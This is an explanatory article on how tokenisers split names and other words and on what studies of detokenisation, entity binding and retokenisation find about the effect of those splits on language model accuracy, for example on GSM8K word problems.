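# How changing names and other surface details alters tokenisation and language model accuracy

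## What does a language model receive when it reads a name?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. Before the model receives any text, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model receives a number for each token rather than the letters themselves. The cuts depend on spelling, so two names that look interchangeable to a person can give the model quite different input. This matters for testing because researchers often rewrite a question with new names to check whether a model can solve the problem or has only memorised its wording.

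Here is a short word problem in two versions:

> Nancy buys 3 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 12 pencils. Nancy gives 8 pencils to a friend, and then Nancy loses 2. How many pencils does Nancy have left?

> Nancie buys 3 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 12 pencils. Nancie gives 8 pencils to a friend, and then Nancie loses 2. How many pencils does Nancie have left?

The answer is 26 both times, and the arithmetic is the same. Replacing only the names in a question is a *name swap*, which is one kind of *surface edit*. A surface edit changes the wording, spelling, names or layout of a question but should leave the correct answer and the way to reach it unchanged.

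### Token numbers, embeddings and positions

Every tokeniser works from a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. The vocabulary of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, has about 200,000 entries. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb for ordinary English that one token is four characters and 100 tokens are 75 words. Most common words have their own token, and the tokeniser splits rarer words into several.

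The number attached to a token is only a label, which the model uses to look up a row in a large table. The row holds a vector (a list of numbers) called the token's *embedding*. These vectors start out arbitrary, and training adjusts them until they are useful for predicting text. This tends to give similar vectors to tokens that occur in similar surroundings.

A name that the tokeniser keeps whole (a *single-token name*) enters the model as one vector, which was learned from occurrences of that name. A name that the tokeniser cuts into two or more tokens (a *split name*) enters as several vectors, which may have little to do with the name. If "Nancy" is split into "N" and "ancy", the vector for "N" is also used for many other words and initials. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023), a study of how models treat first names, bases its experiments on this difference. The vector look-up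 does not convey spelling in either case, so a model can only learn about a token's letters indirectly, from text.

Order matters too, since "Nancy paid Tom" and "Tom paid Nancy" contain the same words. Each token has a position, counted from the start of the input, which the model uses in its calculations. Some models add a position vector to each embedding. Many newer ones instead build the distance between two tokens into the step that compares them. Either way, the model receives the pencil problem as an ordered sequence of numbered tokens.

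### How byte-pair encoding cuts a word

Most current language models split words into smaller pieces with a method called byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a way to compress data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to words because translation systems of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not handle any others. Of the 100 rare words the paper examined from its German training text, 21 were names.

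The method has a training stage and an encoding stage. In training, the program starts with single characters or, in most current versions, single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring pieces occurs in a large body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, adds that token to the vocabulary, and repeats the process. The developers choose the number of merges, and the final vocabulary contains the starting set plus one new token per merge. The program normally merges pieces only within words.

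In encoding, the program breaks new text into single characters and applies the merges in the order in which it learned them. Suppose that training produced only three:

1. a + n → an
2. c + y → cy
3. an + cy → ancy

The two spellings of the name then come out like this:

| Step | Nancy | Nancie |
|---|---|---|
| Single characters | [N][a][n][c][y] | [N][a][n][c][i][e] |
| After merge 1 | [N][an][c][y] | [N][an][c][i][e] |
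| After merge 2 | [N][an][cy] | [N][an][c][i][e] |
| After merge 3 | [N][ancy] | [N][an][c][i][e] |

"Nancie" has no "c" next to a "y", so the second merge never applies, and the third cannot apply without "cy". Changing the end of the name turns two tokens into five. A real tokeniser works in the same way, but it has tens of thousands of merges and would probably split "Nancie" into fewer than five tokens.

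The counting also explains why frequent names tend to stay whole. For "Nancy" to become one token, the list needs a fourth merge, N + ancy, and that pair has to become the most frequent one left before the merges run out. Imagine that the training text contains "Nancy" 4,000 times and "Nancie" 20 times, and that the last merge on the list joined a pair with 500 occurrences. No pair that remains can be more frequent than that, or the program would have joined it earlier. "Nancy" must therefore be whole by then, since any cut inside it would leave a pair that occurs at least 4,000 times. "Nancie" cannot be whole, because the merge that completed it would have joined a pair with only 20 occurrences. The size of the vocabulary thus sets a rough frequency threshold, with names above it whole and names below it in pieces. (How many names clear the bar in real vocabularies is a matter for a later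 section.)

Whether a name gets its own token depends on how often it appears in the text used to train the tokeniser, which may differ from the text used to train the model. A 2023 entry in the software developer Simon Willison's notes on tokenisation (2026) describes a likely example. GPT-4's tokeniser had a single token for " davidjl", apparently part of the username of someone who had posted more than 160,000 times in a Reddit forum devoted to counting. When users asked GPT-4 to repeat the string, it produced "jndl" or "JDL". The username was probably common in the older text used to train the tokeniser but rare in the text used to train the model, so the token's embedding had hardly any training. A name with its own token is usually, but not always, familiar to the model.

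The merges always run in the same order, so the tokeniser always produces the same sequence for the same text, called the text's *canonical tokenisation*. The same vocabulary can allow other tokenisations too. The toy vocabulary allows five ways to cut "Nancy": [N][ancy], [N][an][cy], [N][an][c][y], [N][a][n][cy] and [N][a][n][c][y]. All five spell the name, but only [N][ancy] is canonical. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Broken Tokens?* that the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text. In normal use a model receives only the canonical tokenisation, but researchers can deliberately feed it another, a technique called retokenisation.

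### Two changes in one name swap

A name swap always changes which tokens the model receives. It could not be otherwise, since a token sequence spells out exactly one text and two different names can never share a sequence. A swap sometimes changes the number of tokens as well. The toy merges give examples of both:

| Name | Tokens | Number of tokens | Extra tokens in the pencil problem, compared with "Nancy" |
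|---|---|---|---|
| Nancy | [N][ancy] | 2 | 0 |
| Yancy | [Y][ancy] | 2 | 0 |
| Clancy | [C][l][ancy] | 3 | 4 |
| Nancie | [N][an][c][i][e] | 5 | 12 |

Changing "Nancy" to "Yancy" replaces one token with another and leaves the other tokens in the same positions. Changing it to "Nancie" also makes the question twelve tokens longer, because the name occurs four times and gains three tokens each time.

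A name that takes more tokens also shifts the text after it. In a more realistic case, the original name is one token and the new one is three, so each mention adds two tokens and four mentions add eight. In the pencil problem, the numbers 3 and 12 come after one mention and move two positions later. The 8 comes after two mentions and moves four, the 2 moves six, and the end of the question moves eight. Some distances change too, so the 3 and the 8 are now two positions further apart. The original question has roughly 35 to 40 tokens, so the swap makes it about a fifth longer, although its numbers and verbs stay the same.

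If accuracy drops after a swap like this, the cause could be the extra positions, the unfamiliar tokens, or something else about the name. A swap that keeps the token count the same at every mention at least rules out the extra positions.

### Spaces, capitals and possessives

The name can also have more than one form within a single question. Most tokenisers attach the space before a word to the word's token, so "Nancy" at the very start of a text and " Nancy" in the middle of it are different strings with different token numbers. In an example from OpenAI (the numbers are for demonstration only), " red" in mid-sentence has the number 2266, "Red" at the start of a sentence has 7738, and " Red" with both a space and a capital has a third. *Say Anything but This* (2026), a study of how tokenisers interfere with reasoning, found a substantial number of token pairs that differ only in a leading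 space.

In the pencil problem, the first "Nancy" has no space before it and the other three do. The two forms may differ in their number of tokens as well as their token IDs, because the form with the space is usually far more common in running text and so more likely to be a single token. Typing the name alone into a token-counting tool may therefore give the wrong count for three of the four mentions.

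Capitalisation can also change how a word is split. In GPT-4o's tokeniser, "anyhow" after a space is one token, while "Anyhow" at the start of a sentence is two, "Any" and "how". With the toy merges, "NANCY" becomes five single letters because all three merges apply only to lower case.

Possessives usually add a token. GPT-4o's tokeniser separates *'s* from a name such as "Jane" but keeps it attached in a frequent word such as "she's". Changing "the pencils that Nancy has" to "Nancy's pencils" therefore alters the token sequence in more places than a reader might expect. Accents can also affect tokenisation, because most tokenisers start from bytes. A plain English letter takes one byte but "ñ" or "é" takes two, so an accented name starts the merging process with more pieces than it has letters.

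### The same name in different models

None of these cuts is a property of the name alone. An and Rudinger report that BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, keeps "Nancy" whole, while GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two other models of that period, split it into "N" and "ancy", exactly as the toy list does. (This is the name without a leading space.)

Part of the reason is that BERT's tokeniser, WordPiece, follows a different rule from the byte-pair encoding used by GPT-2 and RoBERTa. *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (Phan, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) describes WordPiece's rule as longest-prefix matching, which repeatedly cuts off the longest token in the vocabulary that matches the start of the remaining text. The two rules can disagree even when the vocabulary is the same. Suppose the merges are, in order, c + y, a + n and an + c (which words like "dance" might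 supply). Byte-pair encoding cuts "Nancy" into [N][an][cy], because "c" has already joined "y" before the third merge is applied. Longest-prefix matching takes "N", then "anc", then "y", which gives [N][anc][y].

The training text also affects how a tokeniser splits a name, even when the rule stays the same. Sennrich and colleagues noticed that if they trained one tokeniser on English and another on German, the same name could be split differently in the two languages, which made it harder for the translation model to learn that the two versions corresponded. They tried training a single tokeniser on both languages, partly to avoid this.

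Tokenisers also change within a family of models. OpenAI's tokenising library assigns the vocabulary cl100k_base to GPT-4 and o200k_base to GPT-4o. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced an updated tokeniser with Claude Opus 4.7 and warned that it could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens as the previous one for the same text. The ratio depends heavily on the text. Willison measured a ratio of 1.46 on the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model (7,335 tokens, up from 5,039) and 1.08 on a 30-page PDF.

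Other releases keep the same tokeniser. According to Anthropic's current developer guide, *Token counting*, the Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models from version 5 to 5.2 share the tokeniser of Opus 4.7, and a prompt has the same token count on all six. OpenAI has not confirmed which tokeniser GPT-6 uses, but it is very likely the same one as GPT-5.5's. Willison cites an experiment in which the developer William Liu ran 31 test texts through seven models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6, and each text had the same token count on all seven.

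Names chosen to test one model may not work for testing another. A careful experiment on tokenisation uses *matched names*, which are alike in frequency, length and social association and differ mainly in how the tokeniser splits them. A researcher might find a good pair for Claude Opus 4.6, with one name kept whole and the other split into three pieces. The tokeniser of Opus 4.7 might split both names, removing the contrast that the experiment depended on. The average rise in token counts doesn't show how any particular name is split. The splits are also hard to check because Anthropic's counting tool returns only a total for the whole request. A tester can learn from it that one version of a question is eight tokens longer than another, but has to infer where the splits fall.

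### GSM8K and the models that take it

Many of the name-swap experiments start from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school maths word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The problems resemble the one about pencils. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic and ends in a single number, which makes marking easy. A model's *accuracy* is the share of questions it answers with the correct final number. The test portion has 1,319 questions, so one percentage point is about 13 questions.

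The tested models are of two kinds. A *base model* has learned only to continue text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. To get answers from base models, Zheng and colleagues had to put the word "Question" before the text and "Answer" after it. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model trained further on requests and suitable responses, and nearly all chatbots are instruction-tuned. Zheng and colleagues tested three small instruction-tuned models on GSM8K. With canonical tokenisation, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 87.3%, Llama-3.1-8B 82.0% and OLMo-2-7B 73.9%.

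## How does a model process a name split into several tokens?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that passes tokens through a stack of layers. Each token position has a *hidden state*, a vector that starts as the token's embedding and changes at every layer. The attention part of a layer brings information from earlier positions into later ones. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. Many of the experiments below use Llama-2-7B, a 32-layer open model that Meta released in 2023.

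Attention only passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. If "Nancy" is split into [N][ancy], the hidden state at [N] contains nothing about "ancy", and the name could still be "Nigel". The model can't join the pieces into a whole name until the last one. Researchers call this joining *detokenisation*.

### From pieces to a whole word

When a model processes a word or known name split into several tokens, a representation of the whole probably overwrites information about the separate tokens. Early evidence came from *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024), which used linear probes, a type of simple classifier, to predict, from the hidden state at each position, the token there or just before it. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a split word or a known name such as "Star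 Wars", but not at other tokens. This evidence is indirect, and it doesn't cover the names of people who are not famous, which are the usual names in maths problems.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's hidden states represent a whole word after it has been split into pieces. They took words that the tokeniser normally keeps whole, cut them at random into two to five pieces, and compared the last piece's hidden state with every embedding in the vocabulary. When "cats" is split into [ca][ts], for example, a model that recombines the pieces should produce a state at [ts] that resembles the embedding of "cats". In Llama-2-7B, the closest embedding at layer 15 was the original word's in more than 80% of cases, and 93.2% of the words matched in at least one layer. Misspelled words, which also break into unusual pieces, matched the correct word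 in at least one layer 66% of the time.

A split name, like any word that the tokeniser always splits, has no embedding of its own to compare with a hidden state. For such words, Kaplan and colleagues took the hidden state of the last piece and inserted it into a new prompt that instructed the model to repeat a word twice. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in up to 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input in training. For 22.6% of the words, the model did not write out the full word with the state from any layer.

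The same study also traced how the model forms a whole word from its pieces, using 5,571 two-token words. In the first two or three layers, the second token attended strongly to the one before it, then this attention fell by up to 90%. The feed-forward networks then added the whole word to the hidden state. When the researchers removed only the updates that pointed to the whole word (about 5% of layers), the share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random updates made little difference.

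One of their tests comes close to measuring how much splitting a name lowers accuracy on a real question. They prompted a fairly small model for the capitals of countries whose names are normally single tokens. Splitting the country's name in two lowered accuracy from 95% to 88%. When they also removed the updates that carried the country's name, accuracy fell to 41%, compared with 74% when they removed updates at random. So the model needs the reassembled word to recall the fact.

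Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the two stages more cleanly using *activation patching*. This means copying part of a model's internal state from one run into another to see what changes. Some word pairs shared a last piece, such as [po][or] and [err][or]. For these pairs, copying one attention output in the second layer of Llama-2-7B from the first word's run into the second's closed 53% of the gap towards the first word on average. Other pairs shared a first piece, such as [fo][lder] and [fo][od]. For these, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the same layer's feed-forward output closed 53%. So attention brings in the earlier piece, and the feed-forward part combines it with the last one. The two stages appeared in all twelve models tested.

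The most extreme split turns every word into single characters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions in this form and tried to decode the original tokens from the hidden states. Across three models and four question sets, they could decode 51% to 97% of the tokens at the best layer. When they blocked attention between characters of the same word in the first five layers, recovery fell in all three models. Subtracting the recovered word from the hidden states greatly reduced accuracy if they started in the early layers but barely affected it if they started late, presumably because the model had already used the word by then.

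The effect on accuracy varied widely. These are the results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens (%) | Accuracy with single characters (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 89.6 | 65.1 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.3 | 85.6 | 6.7 |
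| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6 | 93.3 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0 | 53.3 | 33.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8 | 93.3 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6 | 52.8 | 35.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 83.5 | 25.1 | 58.4 |

Within a family, the larger model loses much less accuracy. Size doesn't fully explain the loss, since Mistral-7B falls to roughly the level of guessing while Qwen2.5-7B barely suffers. The recovery score doesn't fully explain it either. Llama-3.2-3B recovered 70% of the tokens on this test and Qwen2.5-7B only 54%, yet Llama lost far more accuracy. Within a family, models that re-form words more strongly in the early layers tend to be more robust.

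These losses probably overstate the harm from splitting an ordinary name. Every word in the test was split in a way that was rare or absent in the models' training data. The tokeniser splits an ordinary name the same way each time, apart from the effects of spaces and capitals, so training gives a model many examples of how the pieces of a common name fit together, but far fewer for a rare name.

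### Linking a name to its quantities

Solving a word problem takes more than recognising the names. The pencil problem has only one named person, so here is a version with two:

> Nancy has 3 boxes of pencils and Yancy has 5. Nancy gives Yancy 1 box. How many boxes does Yancy have now?

To get the answer, 6, the model has to attach the 3 to Nancy and the 5 to Yancy, keep track of who gave and who received, and retrieve the right number when the question mentions Yancy. Researchers call this attachment *binding*.

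*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a well-known forerunner of this research, examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gave the correct name, "Mary", a higher probability than "John" in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention part. Some heads detect that "John" has already occurred, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

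Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied binding itself, using texts that said, for instance, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds a shared label, a *binding ID*, to the hidden states of a name and its country, and later finds the country whose label matches the name's. To test this, they estimated the vector difference between the first and second labels and used it to swap the labels on the two names. LLaMA-30B then gave each person the other's city, and its accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 1%. Swapping the labels on the countries as well brought accuracy back to at least 97%.

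The labels seem to depend partly on order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a part of the hidden state that encodes whether an item came first, second or third, and showed that changing it changes the binding. Order alone is not enough for long lists, according to Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) in *Mixing Mechanisms*. The position signal blurs in the middle of a list of 20 groups, where it accounted for only about 20% of one model's behaviour. Models then also use the queried word itself, or a direct pointer to the answer. This pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A word problem with two or three people is short enough for position to work well, but the model must still match the name in the question to the same name in the text to tell which position to use.

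Quantities in word problems also change partway through. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) tested texts in which objects swap boxes. Patching the position where the model answers had more effect than patching the end of the sentence about the swap. This suggests that the model works out the final arrangement mainly when it needs the answer, instead of updating a complete record after each event. If the same is true of arithmetic word problems, the model has to find several earlier mentions of "Nancy" when it answers.

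A model can fail to retrieve a binding even when it is present in the hidden state. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 small and medium models lists of eight items, each paired with an action, and asked for the action paired with one item. In the 14 models with enough errors to measure, a probe could still read the correct action from the hidden state in about 32% of the wrong answers, compared with 12.5% by chance. Pushing the hidden state towards the probe's answer raised accuracy in all eight models where they tried it, by 17 points on average.

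In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found a related result in Qwen3-32B. After the model reads "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", Alice's trait is readable at Bob's tokens as well as at her own. But when the model is asked who is tall, only changes at Alice's tokens affect its answer.

Hardly any of this research used split names:

| Study | What the model had to link | Names or items |
|---|---|---|
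| Wang and colleagues | A gift and its recipient | Single-token names, places and objects |
| Feng and Steinhardt | People and countries | Single-token names and countries in the main task |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | People and foods, music, places and so on | Short, common names such as John and Mary |
| Bogdan and Lindsey | Characters and traits | 20 single-token names in the list experiments |
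| Ravulapalli and colleagues | Items and actions | 47 nouns, cut down for each model to those with a single token |

These studies use single-token names because exchanging hidden states between two texts is much simpler when every name occupies one position. They therefore explain how binding works for names like "Mary", but do not establish whether it works as well for names split into several tokens, like "Nancie".

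### Where a split name could cause trouble

A model may fail to combine the pieces of a split name. Experiments have shown this failure with ordinary words, at least when researchers choose the split. Busigin and Pinter compared two ways of cutting "advanced". After [ad][vanced], Llama-2-7B predicted sensible continuations such as "technology". After [advance][d], it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Across their whole word list, the model's top prediction matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time for the fifth of splits that recombined best, and 24% of the time for the worst fifth. Jain, Day and Can (2026) found in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* that training reduces such differences but doesn't remove them.

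The same failure is only a conjecture for names that the tokeniser always splits. Busigin and Pinter had to leave such names out because their method needs a single-token version for comparison. The 22.6% of words that Kaplan and colleagues never decoded are naturally split, but the model may still be able to use a word that it fails to repeat. The model may not need a complete representation of a name to solve a maths problem, because it only has to tell Nancie apart from the other people in the question.

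That is harder if two names share a piece. With the toy merges from the previous section, "Nancy" is [N][ancy] and "Yancy" is [Y][ancy]. Their last pieces start from the same embedding, so the model needs attention to the previous piece to distinguish them. Busigin and Pinter's exchange of "poor" and "error" shows how much can depend on that transfer of information between pieces. If a larger model has heads that flag repeated tokens, like those in GPT-2 small, they could also flag the second [ancy] as a repeat even though the person is new.

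Names with the same first token, such as "Nancy" and "Nancie", create a different risk. When the model writes out its working, it produces a name one token at a time, and after [N] it must choose between [ancy] and [an]. Transformers have attention heads that respond to a repeated token by predicting the token that followed it last time, but here two different tokens have followed [N]. A model could plausibly write the wrong name at this point, but none of the binding experiments tested this.

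The model could also retrieve information from the wrong piece of a name. Feng and Steinhardt noticed that binding information sits both on the name's token and on the token after it. For a split name, it might sit on the last piece, on the following word, or partly on an earlier piece. *Slot Machines* shows that position matters, because a model can fail to use information stored in the wrong place. *Legible Failures* shows that smaller models make retrieval errors even with single-token items. It is unknown whether splitting a name makes these errors more frequent.

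Finally, assembling a name takes up layers that the model could use for something else, though the effect looks small. In Llama-2-7B, Busigin and Pinter found that two-piece words were mostly complete by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6, about a fifth of the way through the network. Going from two pieces to three added about three layers, and each further piece added less than one. Models that add a position vector to each embedding needed 5 to 10 layers, while those that encode relative position by rotating vectors, which are mostly newer, needed 1 to 5. Gur-Arieh and colleagues located the binding signals on the names in Gemma-2-2B between layers 6 and 19. These numbers come from different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a newer model has usually finished assembling a name before it binds anything to that name. No experiment here has shown that the extra layers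 cause wrong answers.

Very little of this evidence comes from large recent models. Experiments on hidden states require access to a model's internals, which outside researchers lack for the leading closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The recombination studies mostly used open models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and the binding studies used models with up to 72 billion.

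Bogdan and Lindsey ran one behavioural test on larger models, using sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which tie two people to one object. Qwen3-32B did little better than chance and Qwen3-235B still made regular mistakes, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, succeeded most consistently. When each fact had its own sentence, as it usually does in a word problem, most models were almost perfect. Binding alone is therefore unlikely to stop a current model from solving a short problem. However, the test did not compare whole names with split ones. The best reason to expect splitting to have only a small effect in today's largest models is the trend with model size in the single-character results, which only cover models up to nine billion parameters.

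## What happens when the text stays the same and only the tokens change?

Swapping a name changes the tokens, but the new name may also be rarer, longer or associated with different people. Retokenisation changes only the tokens, because it splits the same text differently. Meaning, spelling and grammar stay fixed, so if the answer changes, the new split must be the cause. Jain and colleagues therefore prefer this test to typos, paraphrases and layout changes, which also alter the text. Researchers have to feed token IDs directly into the model, so all the results below come from open models.

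### Nine ways to cut one word

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, use the word "revolution" as an example. Suppose a vocabulary contains the 26 single letters plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". These are some of the valid cuts:

- [revolution], the canonical one
- [re][v][ol][ution]
- [r][e][v][ol][ution]
- [re][v][o][l][ution]
- [r][e][v][o][l][u][t][i][o][n]

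The word can be left whole or cut in eight other ways, because "re", "ol" and "ution" can each be spelled in two ways. That makes nine cuts in total. Real vocabularies allow far more. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) counted the valid cuts of test sentences in seven South Asian languages. With Google's Gemma 3 tokeniser, a typical sentence had between 10^54 and 10^72 valid cuts.

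Zheng and colleagues pick one of these nine cuts of "revolution" at random, each with equal probability. At each step, they weight every possible next piece by the number of complete cuts that follow from it. Four cuts start with "r", four with "re" and one with "revolution", so the probabilities for the first piece are 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. Giving the three pieces equal odds would leave the word whole a third of the time. They apply this method to each canonical token separately, so the random cuts can divide the tokeniser's own tokens but never join two of them or move a boundary between them.

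### Three models on twenty benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, 11 multiple-choice and 9 short-answer. Each model received the questions cut into canonical tokens, cut at random and cut into single characters. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and average *retention* over all 20 benchmarks. Retention is the score with the new cut as a percentage of the score with the canonical one.

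| | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, canonical tokens (%) | 87.3 | 82.0 | 73.9 |
| GSM8K, random cuts (%) | 81.2 | 70.3 | 50.8 |
| GSM8K, single characters (%) | 78.8 | 66.0 | 38.1 |
| Average retention, random cuts (%) | 93.4 | 87.7 | 73.1 |
| Average retention, single characters (%) | 90.8 | 79.4 | 62.0 |

Splitting the text into tokens at random lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6.1 points for Qwen, 11.7 for Llama and 23.1 for OLMo. Zheng and colleagues emphasise how small the losses are, which is fair for Qwen, since most of these token sequences were probably absent from its training data. But OLMo's number of correct answers fell by almost a third, although the text was identical. The model with the highest accuracy under canonical tokenisation also kept the largest share of that accuracy, and the least accurate model kept the smallest.

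Maths word problems seem somewhat more sensitive to random cuts than other short-answer tests. Retention on GSM8K works out at 93.0% for Qwen, 85.7% for Llama and 68.7% for OLMo, compared with short-answer benchmark averages of 94.6%, 90.3% and 75.4%. The numbers in the problems may be part of the reason. Llama's tokeniser keeps up to three digits together, so a random cut can split "12" into [1][2] as well as breaking up the words around it.

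Multiple-choice retention was lower still, at 92.4%, 85.6% and 71.2%. In those tests the model had to choose an answer immediately, without any working. In the short-answer tests it could write a longer response, and it did so in canonical tokens even when the question was in unusual ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this helps because each new token then depends partly on the canonical tokens the model has just produced. If so, writing out its working gives a model some protection against unusual tokenisation in the question.

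Of the 20 benchmarks, Winograd comes closest to testing whether a model can keep track of people. Its questions ask which of two candidates a pronoun refers to. Random cuts lowered Qwen's accuracy by 16.8 points, its largest loss on any benchmark, to not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Llama and OLMo lost only about 9 points each, less than on many other benchmarks. These results are too mixed to conclude that recutting harms reference to people in particular.

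The same study tested whether splitting text into smaller tokens affects performance by using BPE-dropout, which applies the tokeniser's merges but skips each one with a set probability. With the toy merges from earlier, "Nancy" normally becomes [N][ancy], but skipping the last merge leaves [N][an][cy]. A higher skip probability produces more and shorter tokens. Performance generally fell as the token sequence grew longer relative to the canonical one, and the trend across tasks was statistically significant (p = 0.003).

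### Tasks where another cut works better

The canonical cut isn't always the best one. Zheng and colleagues built four tasks in which they expected a different cut to help Llama-3.1-8B, and it helped in all four:

| Task | Alternative cut | Canonical (%) | Alternative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | Single characters | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| Finding words to fit an acronym | Single characters | 49.7 | 57.4 |
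| Choosing a description of a piece of code | Single characters | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | Digits grouped from the right | 36.5 | 70.2 |

The most striking result is in arithmetic, where grouping digits differently nearly doubled accuracy with no further training. Llama's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes [849][207][991][3]. Grouping from the right gives [8][492][079][913], which matches the way people write 8,492,079,913. The last token then always counts units, the one before it thousands, and so on, however long the number is.

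So a model can fail a sum because of how the tokeniser groups the digits, even though it can do the same sum when they are grouped better. This probably matters little for GSM8K, where most numbers are short enough to fit in one group. The gains also don't show what happens with names, because the researchers picked tasks that depend on individual letters or digits, and a model seldom needs to spell a name to solve a word problem.

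### Why base models fail where instruction-tuned ones cope

All of those results come from instruction-tuned models, and base models did much worse. When Zheng and colleagues gave base models everyday requests split into single-character tokens, at most 32% of the words in the replies were among the 10,000 most common English words. For example, the reply to a recipe request from someone who liked having guests included the phrase "haviin gauests". Most of the improvement came in the first stage of instruction tuning.

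Llama-3.1-8B could usually read a word split into single-character tokens, so the base models had not simply failed to understand the words. When asked to repeat such a word, the base version succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. But neither version could reliably tell a correctly spelled word split this way from a real misspelling in canonical tokens. When shown one of each and asked which was misspelled, the base version was right 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 55.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

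The difference may arise because a base model continues a text in the style in which it began, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to reply in fluent text to whatever comes before. A prompt that looks badly typed would therefore lead a base model to produce a badly typed continuation. Further experiments with a small Llama model support this explanation. After ordinary instruction tuning, 79% of the words in its replies were common English words. When the researchers removed the markers that separate request from response in the training examples, the figure fell to 7%. When they kept the markers but replaced the real requests with the opening part of each response, it was 18%. So the model needed both the markers and real requests in its training examples to learn to reply fluently.

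A wrong answer from a base model is therefore harder to interpret. It may have understood the question and then produced garbled working.

### How far the hidden states move

Jain and colleagues studied the same question by examining the model's hidden states. They used OLMo-2-7B, for which they had checkpoints from many points in training, and prompts from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems. For each prompt, they split about half of the tokens differently, took the hidden state at the last token, and subtracted the corresponding hidden state from the canonical version. If the model processed both versions identically, the difference would be zero.

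The difference was large early in training and then shrank, though never to zero, except in the final layer, where it grew. The researchers interpret this growth as a remaining sensitivity that appears just before the model chooses its next token. But it may simply result from rescaling, since they also note that a rescaling step is the only difference between the final layer and the one before it. With typos, too, the average difference settled over training in every layer except the last, where it grew.

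Another of their tests shows more directly that the model recognises recut text. They gave the model 50 Wikipedia passages and measured how well it predicted each token, using *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Without any context, the average was about 2.5, which corresponds to a typical probability of 8%. When a randomly cut copy of the passage came first, the average for the canonical version fell to about 0.06, a typical probability of 94%. The model had never trained on such cuts, yet it could use one to predict the normal text almost perfectly. This ability also grew gradually over training.

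### Problems that a model solves only under another cut

If a recut prompt produces a slightly different hidden state, it can also produce a different answer. To measure how often this helps, Jain and colleagues defined *pass@retok(k)*, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen cuts of a question leads to a correct answer. If a researcher has tried n cuts and c of them worked, then

$$\text{pass@retok}(k) = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

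The fraction is the probability that all k chosen cuts failed. If two of ten cuts worked, pass@retok(1) is 20% and pass@retok(3) is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The model always takes its most probable next token, so its answer can change only when the cut changes. The experiment used 151 versions of each question, the canonical one and 30 at each of five rates of recutting.

The measure is modelled on an older one, pass@k, in which the prompt keeps its canonical tokenisation and the model picks its next tokens partly at random. *Improving Self Consistency in LLMs through Probabilistic Tokenization* (2024) had already reported consistent gains on four reasoning tasks from sampling different tokenisations of a prompt.

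For OLMo-2-7B, ordinary random sampling beat retokenisation on GSM8K, and by a wider margin on HumanEval. Retokenisation also made many problems harder, but it reduced the chance of failure on some, and a few HumanEval problems were solvable only with a non-canonical tokenisation. Jain and colleagues tried 256 tokenisations of each of five problems, and only 20 of the 1,280 attempts produced a program that passed the tests.

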